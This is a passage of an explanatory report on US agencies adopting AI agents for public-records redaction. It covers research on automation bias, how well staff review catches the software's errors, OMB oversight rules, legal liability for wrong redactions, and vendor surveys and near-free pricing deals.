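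Agencies may also keep the workings of their tools secret. In a journal article summarised in the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study*, the legal writer Ronald Capaldi proposes auditing the algorithms that agencies use for FOIA and requiring agencies to explain publicly how they use them. He also wants the trade-secret exemption clarified so that agencies can't use it to hide the procedures of the contractors who run these systems.

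That concern applies to HHS, which stressed in its 2025 notice that Anata alone owned the technology and that no other vendor had access to it. A requester who asked why the software blacks out certain passages might be told that the reason is confidential. Google's skills should be easier to publish because they are written instructions. An agency that wrote its own could post them with its FOIA rules.

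Agencies respond by pointing to the backlog and to human approval. *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing*, from the University of Maryland College of Information, argues that without AI, conscientious FOIA offices will be overwhelmed as government records become electronic. Some requesters also file in bulk. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Metric Media, a network of more than a thousand news sites filled with auto-generated articles, had filed thousands of public records requests.

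Delay also keeps information from the public. A reporter investigating a contract might rather have a file with a few unnecessary redactions this month than one with fewer redactions after the contracted work is finished. If faster redaction also lets HHS publish records that nobody has requested yet, the public could get more information overall, even if each page shows slightly less.

The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency* argues that people also make mistakes without software. This is a fair point, and lawyers who labelled the White House papers disagreed with each other on about one paragraph in six. But the argument supports AI only if the software makes fewer or less harmful mistakes on the same records, and none of these agencies has published that comparison.

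Human approval is the more important part of the reply, and HHS has promised that qualified FOIA professionals will test and review everything the AI produces. How well such review works is a separate question. Review also reduces the promised time savings. HHS's software needed eight hours for 13,089 pages, but a careful check could add several weeks of staff time. An agency under pressure to clear its backlog will be tempted to shorten the review, even though it protects requesters.

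If that happens, official statistics are unlikely to show it. Agencies' annual FOIA reports count each exemption only once per request, so a tool could double the number of redactions in a file without changing the reported totals.

If backlogs fall, the AI's effect would be especially hard to measure at HHS. The department planned to move six of its nine FOIA centres onto a single tracking system in 2026, which might also reduce its backlog. The change had already delayed some of its quarterly figures for 2025. To isolate the AI's effect, HHS would need to compare similar requests handled with and without it.

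## Whether staff review catches the errors

Google promises that a person will approve each consequential step, and agencies say much the same to critics of AI redaction. Approval protects a requester only if that person notices the software's mistakes. Researchers have studied for decades how well people catch such mistakes, mostly in aviation and medicine. The results are less bleak than the usual warnings suggest, but they depend heavily on who checks and how.

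### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to a summary of the research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it produces two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, such as when a FOIA officer accepts a mistakenly proposed redaction of a laboratory result. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag, such as when an officer releases a page with a home address that the agent didn't mark.

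*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of those cases and gave up a correct answer in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments.

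Experts must have accepted bad advice more than 7% of the time when they had a correct answer and the AI contradicted it, because the 560 assessments behind that figure also include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The experts had also formed their own view before seeing the AI's, whereas a FOIA officer looking at a page already covered in proposed redactions has not.

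The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as an AI system's. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. If redaction software lets reviewers accept a suggestion with one click but makes them choose a reason from a menu to reject it, they will probably let more wrong redactions through. An agency could avoid this by making both choices equally quick, or by asking for a reason either way.

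Other studies have found that review works well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. These participants judged things they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and had reason to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no automation bias.

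That is encouraging for experienced FOIA officers, who know the law and the agency's files, but less so for a temporary contractor with a queue to clear. Thirteen studies is also a small sample, and experts may well take more care in an experiment than in their daily work.

How software presents its suggestions also affects how much people rely on them. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A reviewer can easily check a note that a nine-digit number is a Social Security number, but a paragraph on why a ranger's recommendation counts as internal deliberation is hard to check and may only make a wrong redaction look well reasoned.

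An officer who decided before seeing the software's marks would have to read each page without them, which would use up much of the time the software saves. An agency could reserve this method for the deliberative exemption, where the software is weakest, and for a random sample of everything else.

### Reviewing 10,000 suggestions

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 suggestions and 3% of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of the 300 errors will correct 210 and leave 90. At one minute per suggestion, the review takes 167 hours, or just over four working weeks for one person. If the agency shortens the review, reviewers will probably catch fewer errors:

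| Reading time per suggestion | Total review time | Share of errors caught (assumed) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 167 hours | 70% | 90 |
| 30 seconds | 83 hours | 50% | 150 |
| 10 seconds | 28 hours | 20% | 240 |

Nobody has measured how quickly the catch rate falls in FOIA work, and research in other fields is mixed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an older review that found people are especially likely to skip independent checks under a heavy mental load. But in the pathology experiment, experts under time pressure gave up correct answers about as often as those without it, although their estimates in those cases were further from the truth. Moderate haste may therefore do less damage than assumed in the table, but nobody can read an email thread in ten seconds.

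A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily leave fewer errors. If the AI's error rate halved to 1.5% and the agency responded by cutting reading time until reviewers caught only 40% of the errors, 90 would still remain.

HHS's first test had about 11 redactions a page, so a reviewer who spent a minute on each page would have about five seconds per redaction. Many would be repeats of the same name and take almost no time to check, but the few that depend on legal judgement would need far more than five seconds.

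Reviewers also introduce errors. If they wrongly rejected 1% of the 9,700 correct suggestions, they would add 97 mistakes to the 90 they had missed. None of these figures includes passages the agent should have flagged but didn't.

An agency can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some itself. Airport security services do this when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A FOIA office could plant 100 wrong suggestions in its reviewers' queue and, before releasing the records, remove any the reviewers missed. If they caught 70, they would probably catch between about 60% and 80% of errors of that kind overall. Repeating the test after staff cuts or a rise in workload would show whether the review still worked.

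### Whether agencies have enough reviewers

*Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports remarks made by Rudolf Rojas, IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), on 21 October 2026, the day after Google announced the product. Rojas said that the government could no longer keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks or approves what an AI system does. He called the practice untenable because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

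USDA lost 21% of its workforce in 2025, according to *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026).

Rojas did want agents to have minimal privileges, and he would let them run without a person only at an agency that had a strong risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone to protect them. These measures limit the damage a faulty or hijacked agent can do to an agency's systems. But an agent with access to a single folder could still withhold the wrong sentence from a document in it, and network monitoring would show nothing unusual.

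Rojas presented USDA's network protection as a model, but the USDA Office of Inspector General (2026) found in May that the department had not adequately carried out security authorisations or risk assessments for all its AI uses. The office blamed a process that put adopting AI ahead of the cybersecurity and governance controls in federal guidance.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagrees with Rojas. At the same event, he supported keeping people in the loop and compared using AI to giving a child a gun, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences". Yildirim reported that Phogat's agency is acquiring a Google AI tool for records requests.

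The Department of Transportation is closer to Rojas's position. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reported that Ankur Saini, a technology chief there, saw no option but to take the human out for some uses, because people would otherwise always be the "limiting factor". One of the agencies Saini works for handles about 500,000 vehicle inspections a year in an industry with around seven million drivers. Saini wanted agents to take over low-risk steps, such as asking a haulage company for its documents. If an agent asks for the wrong document, the company will probably say so, but a requester can't point out that a sentence was wrongly redacted when they can't read it.

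Supporters of automation argue that it gives experts more time for hard cases, and FOIA offices do have routine work that could be automated. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated journalists' requests for more than a decade, writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025. Michele Kimball's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information*, also published by the institute, describes staff overwhelmed by large, complex and repetitive requests at agencies that have fallen behind in using technology.

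Marshall would let AI acknowledge requests, answer questions about their progress, and sort and deduplicate documents, because mistakes in these tasks are not very serious. That seems right for acknowledgments and progress updates, but less so for deduplication, because discarding the wrong copy can lose a record.

The argument also depends on the agency keeping its experts. Suppose ten reviewers spend half their time on routine steps, and software takes over all of those steps. If all ten stay, the time for hard cases doubles. If the agency cuts the team to five, hard cases get no more time than before, and the five also have to check the software's work.

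Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025) reported that Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for the loss of thousands of employees. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* warns that agencies that have lost many people and much expertise to layoffs will find it harder to oversee AI effectively.

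### Federal rules on agencies' use of AI

Federal agencies can't simply drop human oversight of their most consequential uses of AI. The main rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and operations. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo better known as M-25-21, tells agencies to adopt AI faster but sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition includes effects on privacy and on access to critical government services.

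For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real-world use;
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk;
- monitor the AI's performance and look for harmful effects;
- train the staff who use it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- give people whom its decisions affect a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
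- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that can't inspect a company's model can test it by asking the service questions and examining its answers. Most buyers of Gemini would have to test it this way.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The inspector general found that USDA missed the deadline, according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*.

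OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the officer must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. OMB also exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and that the chief AI officer certifies, though agencies must still follow the safeguards where practicable. Tests of Gemini for government services could qualify as pilots, so an agency might use the preview on high-impact work before putting all the safeguards in place.

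A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It directs agencies to initially determine whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. That is difficult for a general agent, because an agency might use the same subscription to summarise a press release and to check a benefit application.

In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) added rules for buying language models. Contracts must require the model to comply with principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and agencies must give users a way to report violations. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. It doesn't address how well staff review the model's work.

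M-25-21 and M-25-22 still appear to be in force. In early July 2026, the White House's list of OMB memoranda included no successor to either, and Marshall treated M-25-21 as the current policy at the end of September.

### Whether records and benefits work is high-impact

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding applications for critical federal benefits, checking whether people remain eligible, or detecting fraud. An official who thinks a particular use of this kind isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

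M-25-21 applies only to federal agencies, but states handle applications for many federally funded benefits, including SNAP. Missouri could therefore use Google's agent to compare applicants' payslips without following the memorandum, although the benefit programme's own rules would still apply.

Records requests are not on OMB's list, and Marshall calls the omission a mistake. OMB says the list is not exhaustive, and redaction could still meet the general definition, since publishing someone's home address clearly affects their privacy. It is less clear whether the AI's suggestion is a "principal basis" for a release that an officer has approved. OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but also that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision.

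Whether staff review catches errors should depend on how reviewers work. An officer who reads each passage and regularly rejects suggestions is making a separate decision, but one who accepts 99% of them at five seconds each may not be, unless the suggestions are good enough to justify that rate. An agency could test this by planting errors in the review queue. If officers accepted nearly all the suggestions and missed most of the planted errors, that would be strong evidence that the AI was making the decisions.

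Agencies have an incentive to read the definition narrowly because that avoids the extra work. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, took a similarly narrow view in August 2026. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the agency advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, even though hiring is on OMB's list. A FOIA office could argue just as plausibly that its software only supports redaction.

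The Justice Department could settle the matter for FOIA offices by issuing guidance on AI in FOIA work. A subcommittee of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee, on which Marshall served, called for that guidance in 2024. Marshall wrote in September 2026 that the department had not issued it.

### Who answers for a wrong redaction

If an agency withholds something it should have released, the requester sues the agency, not Google or the employee who accepted the suggestion. The agency has to prove that an exemption applies, and it cannot use the software's suggestion as a legal ground for withholding. The judge decides the question without deferring to the agency.

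The agency usually makes its case with a sworn statement from an official and a Vaughn index. The index is named after Robert Vaughn, a law professor who asked for reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. The government refused and defended its refusal in general terms. The appeals court in Washington recognised that a requester can't effectively dispute claims about documents that only the government has read. It required the government to itemise what it was withholding and explain which exemption covered each part and why.

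For Dana Ruiz's email about the campground, an entry might give the date, sender and recipient, and state that the agency withheld one sentence under the fifth exemption. It would describe the sentence as a ranger's recommendation, made six days before the decision, and explain what harm releasing it would cause, without revealing what it says. An AI agent could copy the date and names from the email. The official who signs the statement has to vouch for the explanation, and may have to recheck the redaction if the original reviewer spent only five seconds on it. An agency that rushes its review could therefore lose some of the time it saved to legal work.

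The judge can read the disputed records in private, order the agency to release them, and make the government pay the requester's legal fees. In rare cases, the judge finds that staff may have acted arbitrarily or capriciously, which triggers an investigation that can lead to discipline for the employee primarily responsible for the withholding. An officer who approves AI redactions therefore has a personal reason to read them.

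In practice the courts are a weaker check than this suggests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Restoring Judicial Review Under the Freedom of Information Act*, Ryan Mulvey points out that only a small number of requests reach court. He argues that judges often decide those cases by accepting agencies' statements uncritically, while requesters lack the facts to challenge them. Judges could therefore accept a polished, AI-written justification even if it were wrong.

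Evidence of how an agency reviewed the software's suggestions may also disappear. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* treats AI outputs and audit trails as federal records only in some circumstances, such as when an agency relies on them to make a decision. Agencies may destroy some of those records once they no longer need them. Requesters generally have six years to sue, so an agency that expects to defend its redactions should keep the suggestions and its reviewers' responses for at least that long.

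People have less protection when an agency releases too much information. If an agency accidentally publishes someone's home address or medical details, that person may be able to sue it under the Privacy Act of 1974. To win damages, though, they must show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and that they lost money as a result. A hurried reviewer's mistake would rarely meet that test.

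## What surveys and contracts show about adoption and price

Weak review does more harm as more agencies use AI agents. In a survey Google ran with theCUBE Research and ECI Research, 96.3% of agencies had deployed agents in some form, but only 9% had deployed them across the whole agency. Respondents named old data silos and integration as the main barriers.

### Surveys by sellers

The decimal place in 96.3% doesn't show how precise the estimate is, since 52 people out of 54 would produce that figure, and so would 289 out of 300. It also matters whether each respondent spoke for a different agency. Kelly (2026), a Google vice-president, announced in *New Google Public Sector research shows that nearly 90% of federal agencies* that nearly 90% of federal agencies were already using AI, based on a survey of 250 federal IT leaders and influencers. Several of them could have worked for the same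 department, in which case the percentage describes people rather than agencies.

"In some form" is also a broad phrase. An office testing one agent counts the same as a department running hundreds. The answer also depends on what the respondent thinks an agent is. In a report on federal agencies, the consulting firm EY described agents as software that works towards a goal without constant human command and takes initiative instead of only answering questions. A chatbot that searches a document store when asked wouldn't fit that description, but many officials would probably count it as an agent.

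Other surveys by sellers gave lower figures. Google Cloud reported in early 2026 that 55% of 251 senior public-sector leaders said their organisations were using agents. Salesforce's *The Rise of the Agentic Government*, based on a study by the research firm IDC, put adoption at 82% of the US government organisations surveyed. Use may have risen quickly, but some of the reported rise could reflect access to agents rather than use of them. Once Google added its agent-building tool to GenAI.mil, a Defense Department official could truthfully say that the department had agents, even if nobody in their office had built one.

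Readiness seems to lag behind adoption. According to Market Connections' *State & Local Government Agentic AI Readiness Report*, which the software company OutSystems sponsored, 70% of state and local leaders considered their agencies at least somewhat prepared for agents. Even by that low standard, the share is smaller than the share Salesforce found had already adopted agents. The two surveys asked different people, so the comparison is rough. Some agencies may also have deployed agents before they were ready.

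A seller's survey can show what officials say about their own agencies and which problems they complain about, but it is much weaker evidence of how many agencies get useful work from the software. Google's sales staff can use the 96.3% figure to persuade a hesitant agency that it is behind, and the 9% figure to persuade the others that there is more to buy. The reported barriers are the ones Google's connectors are meant to remove, but they are still believable because HHS connected its FOIA pilot to its record systems last.

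Officials may also overrate their own agencies. EY found a "significant confidence gap" among federal decision-makers in finance, IT and personnel, who gave their agencies top marks in critical areas although change had been slow. EY sells advice on such change, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap.

### Official and independent counts

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A July 2025 GAO review found 571 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, of which 282 involved generative AI. About three-quarters of the listed uses in 2024 were therefore older kinds of AI, such as software that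 sorts images or predicts equipment failures. The generative share has very likely grown since then.

An inventory counts uses rather than agencies, so it can't be used to check the 96.3% figure. It does list the individual uses, so outsiders can ask about a particular one.

GAO also distinguished between AI that agencies set out to buy and AI that suppliers brought to them. If a supplier adds an agent to software an agency already has, the agency may report an agent it never chose.

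Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counted new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. It found 489 between January 2022 and September 2023, and 1,743 between then and March 2026. The monthly rate rose from about 24 to about 58.

This method misses AI that is included in a larger software contract, and near-free deals make it even less reliable. An agency could give Gemini to every employee for less than a dollar and barely appear in spending data. Google could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many government employees used one of its agents in a given month and what they used it for.

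### Forty-seven cents

GSA announced in August 2025 that agencies would pay "$0.47 per agency" for Google's AI tools, in an offer "valid through 2026". It did not describe the charge as annual, but CADE's *Google launches Gemini AI for government* gave the price as $0.50 per year. TechRadar's *Google has an all-new Gemini AI service* gave it as $0.47 and said the deal would last one year. In November 2026, Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* described the price as $0.47 per agency for one year.

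Each agency probably paid 47 cents once, for all its staff, for an offer that lasted about a year. CADE seems to have rounded the price and treated the length of the offer as a billing period. The difference doesn't matter in the first year but could afterwards, because a subscription at 47 cents a year would suggest the same price next year, while a one-year promotion would not.

"Through 2026" probably meant the federal fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2026. Google's offer was due to expire then, along with the $1 deals from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google first extended its offer to 15 November. Two days after that deadline, GSA's website listed a new one, 28 February 2027. Will reported the change on 18 November and mentioned no new price. Google refused to comment.

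The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so an agency planning its fiscal year 2027 budget knows Gemini's price for only the first five months.

The deal also gives agencies 20% off the list price of Google's own cloud services, which implies that the 47 cents doesn't cover them. An agency that copied a large archive into Google Cloud to get better search results could therefore face a substantial storage bill, even though the AI is almost free.

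### The price of the new product

Google has not published a price for Gemini for government services. Will's launch report mentioned the 47-cent deal without linking it to the new product. Will later wrote, summarising GSA's website, that the deal includes Gemini, Google's AI platform and tools, and cloud products with FedRAMP High authorisation. "AI platform and tools" is broad enough to include the new product, but GSA hasn't said that it does. An agency should get the answer in writing before it builds anything.

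GSA negotiated the deal for federal agencies, so it does not cover Missouri or a county clerk's office. Even with a free licence, many of these agencies would need to pay a partner firm to install the connectors.

The records agents might also cost more than the general assistant. In September 2025, HHS gave notice that it was seeking a redaction pilot from Anata, which it valued at $3,678,300. Around the same time, it was giving its staff ChatGPT under a $1 OneGov deal. A nearly free general chatbot evidently didn't meet the FOIA office's needs, and Google will know what HHS was willing to pay for a tool that might.

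### What rivals charge

OpenAI and Anthropic have both ended their $1 prices. Will's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) describe what replaced them. A smaller supplier joined the two companies in October, according to Konkel's *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (2026).

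| Supplier | Price | Who can buy | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini for Government) | $0.47 per agency, 20% off cloud services | Federal agencies | Until 28 February 2027 |
| OpenAI | 50% off usage, no platform fee or minimum | Federal, state, local and tribal governments | 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 40% off usage, no minimum | Federal agencies | Announced 27 October 2026 |
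| (US)AI | Discounts on software licences and pilots | Government customers | Until 30 September 2028 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge customers for each token, a piece of text that averages somewhat less than a word, that a model reads or writes. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they read the results of every search and tool before choosing the next step. *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) summarises a McKinsey report that said agents use five to 30 times as many tokens per task. This account is secondhand, but the range is plausible for software that may search dozens of times.

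The bill for a single records request could still be small. Suppose a model reads the 13,089 pages in HHS's first test, at 700 tokens a page and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. One reading costs about $46, and thirty cost about $1,400, plus a charge for the model's output. Staff would need 218 hours to review the same pages, which would cost the agency many times more.

The cost is harder to predict across a whole department. The analyst firm Gartner told buyers that suppliers are not open about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost, FedScoop reported. A FOIA office that runs agents over entire mail archives would be a heavy user.

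According to Blake's summary, McKinsey advised budgeting at unsubsidised prices and setting hard spending limits. In records work, a department close to its limit gives an officer a reason to stop a search early, and the requester would never know. Under a flat price, the officer can tell the agent to try fifty more search terms at no extra cost.

### HHS and the award to Anthropic

On 19 October 2026, the day before Google named HHS as an early user of its new product, HHS gave notice that it would buy Anthropic's Claude without open competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) described the award as an interim measure. The $1 offer was about to end, and HHS wanted to keep Claude running until it could hold a competition and sign agreements with several suppliers.

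HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. Its reasons were that Anthropic owns Claude and that the requirement was to continue the existing Claude service. Both are true, but any agency could give the same reasons for keeping any product it already uses.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She said the listed services were fairly general for a chatbot and called the claim that only Claude could provide them a questionable use of the rules. If switching was too difficult or expensive, she said, HHS had negotiated badly despite many warnings.

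HHS has a reasonable case for a short extension. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reported that the whole department got access to Claude in December 2025. Turning off a tool that people use every day, then bringing in another after a competition a few months later, would waste a lot of staff time. The strength of that case depends on how long the "interim" period lasts.

The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, began switching its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported in March that HHS had confirmed it was phasing out Claude. By October, either the phase-out was unfinished or HHS had reversed it.

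### The case for near-free pricing

A low price lets an agency try several products before committing to one. HHS did this within about a year, with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all in use somewhere in the department. If each had cost millions of dollars, HHS would probably have chosen one based on demonstrations and sales documents, much as it chose Anata.

Ed Forst, who heads GSA, said at Google's October summit that his first year had been about "experimentation" and getting people comfortable, as Will reported. He also said GSA was nearly able to claim that it had saved a million hours of work, which equals a year's work for about 480 full-time employees. He did not explain how GSA had measured the hours saved.

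GSA put OneGov's total savings at nearly $1.7 billion in September 2026, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. That is $400 per employee, or more than two years of the $15 monthly licence fee that OpenAI waived. GSA presumably compared the promotional prices with normal ones. If so, the total includes software that agencies would not have bought at the normal price, and Congress can't use it to work out how much less the government spent.

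Buying for the whole government at once should also give GSA more bargaining power. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said that agencies used to buy through resellers who each negotiated separately. The new deals offer some support for her view, because OpenAI and Anthropic still give large discounts now that the promotions are over. GSA described OpenAI's 27-month agreement as "stable, discounted pricing", but a 50% discount keeps the price stable only if the list price doesn't change, so agencies should check whether the agreement limits list price increases.

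Competition may hold prices down. According to Blake, McKinsey estimated that the cost of running a fixed level of AI capability has fallen roughly tenfold a year. An agency satisfied with last year's model could pay less even without a subsidy, if the supplier still offers that model.

### The case against it

Tillipman argued in a paper, which FedScoop reported on in August, that the government has already lost its leverage because of the steep discounts. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. She noted that federal purchasing rules warn against entry prices below cost, because a supplier can raise its price once the customer depends on it. HHS's notice two months later fits that prediction well. HHS got a promotional price, made the tool available to its whole workforce, and then wrote that no other product would meet its needs.

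Near-free offers can also keep out competitors that can't afford to match them. *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wakeman, 2025) reports that Ask Sage, which sells AI software to government, protested both deals to GAO in August 2025. The company alleged that the deals avoided competition, broke pricing and security requirements, and would lead to dependence. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the outcome, and it filed before GSA announced Google's deal. Still, GSA did not sign its first direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026.

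A supplier can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to price. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, GSA removed the company from its main purchasing schedule and from USAi, GSA's shared AI service for agencies. Seven or eight months later, GSA signed the new discount deal with the company. In the meantime, an agency that relied only on Claude for records work would have had to rebuild its process while requests with legal deadlines were still open.

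Gemini for government services could be harder to leave than a chatbot. An agency that left could probably take some parts with it, such as its skills and any MCP servers it had built. It would probably have to recreate the copied indexes, the permission settings and the agents that staff built with Google's tool. Partner agents might work only on Google's platform.

An agency can limit that dependence most easily during the preview, while Google still wants reference customers. It could ask for a ceiling on the renewal price and the right to export its skills and logs. It could also keep the closed requests it used to test Google's agents and run them through a rival's product before the price changes.
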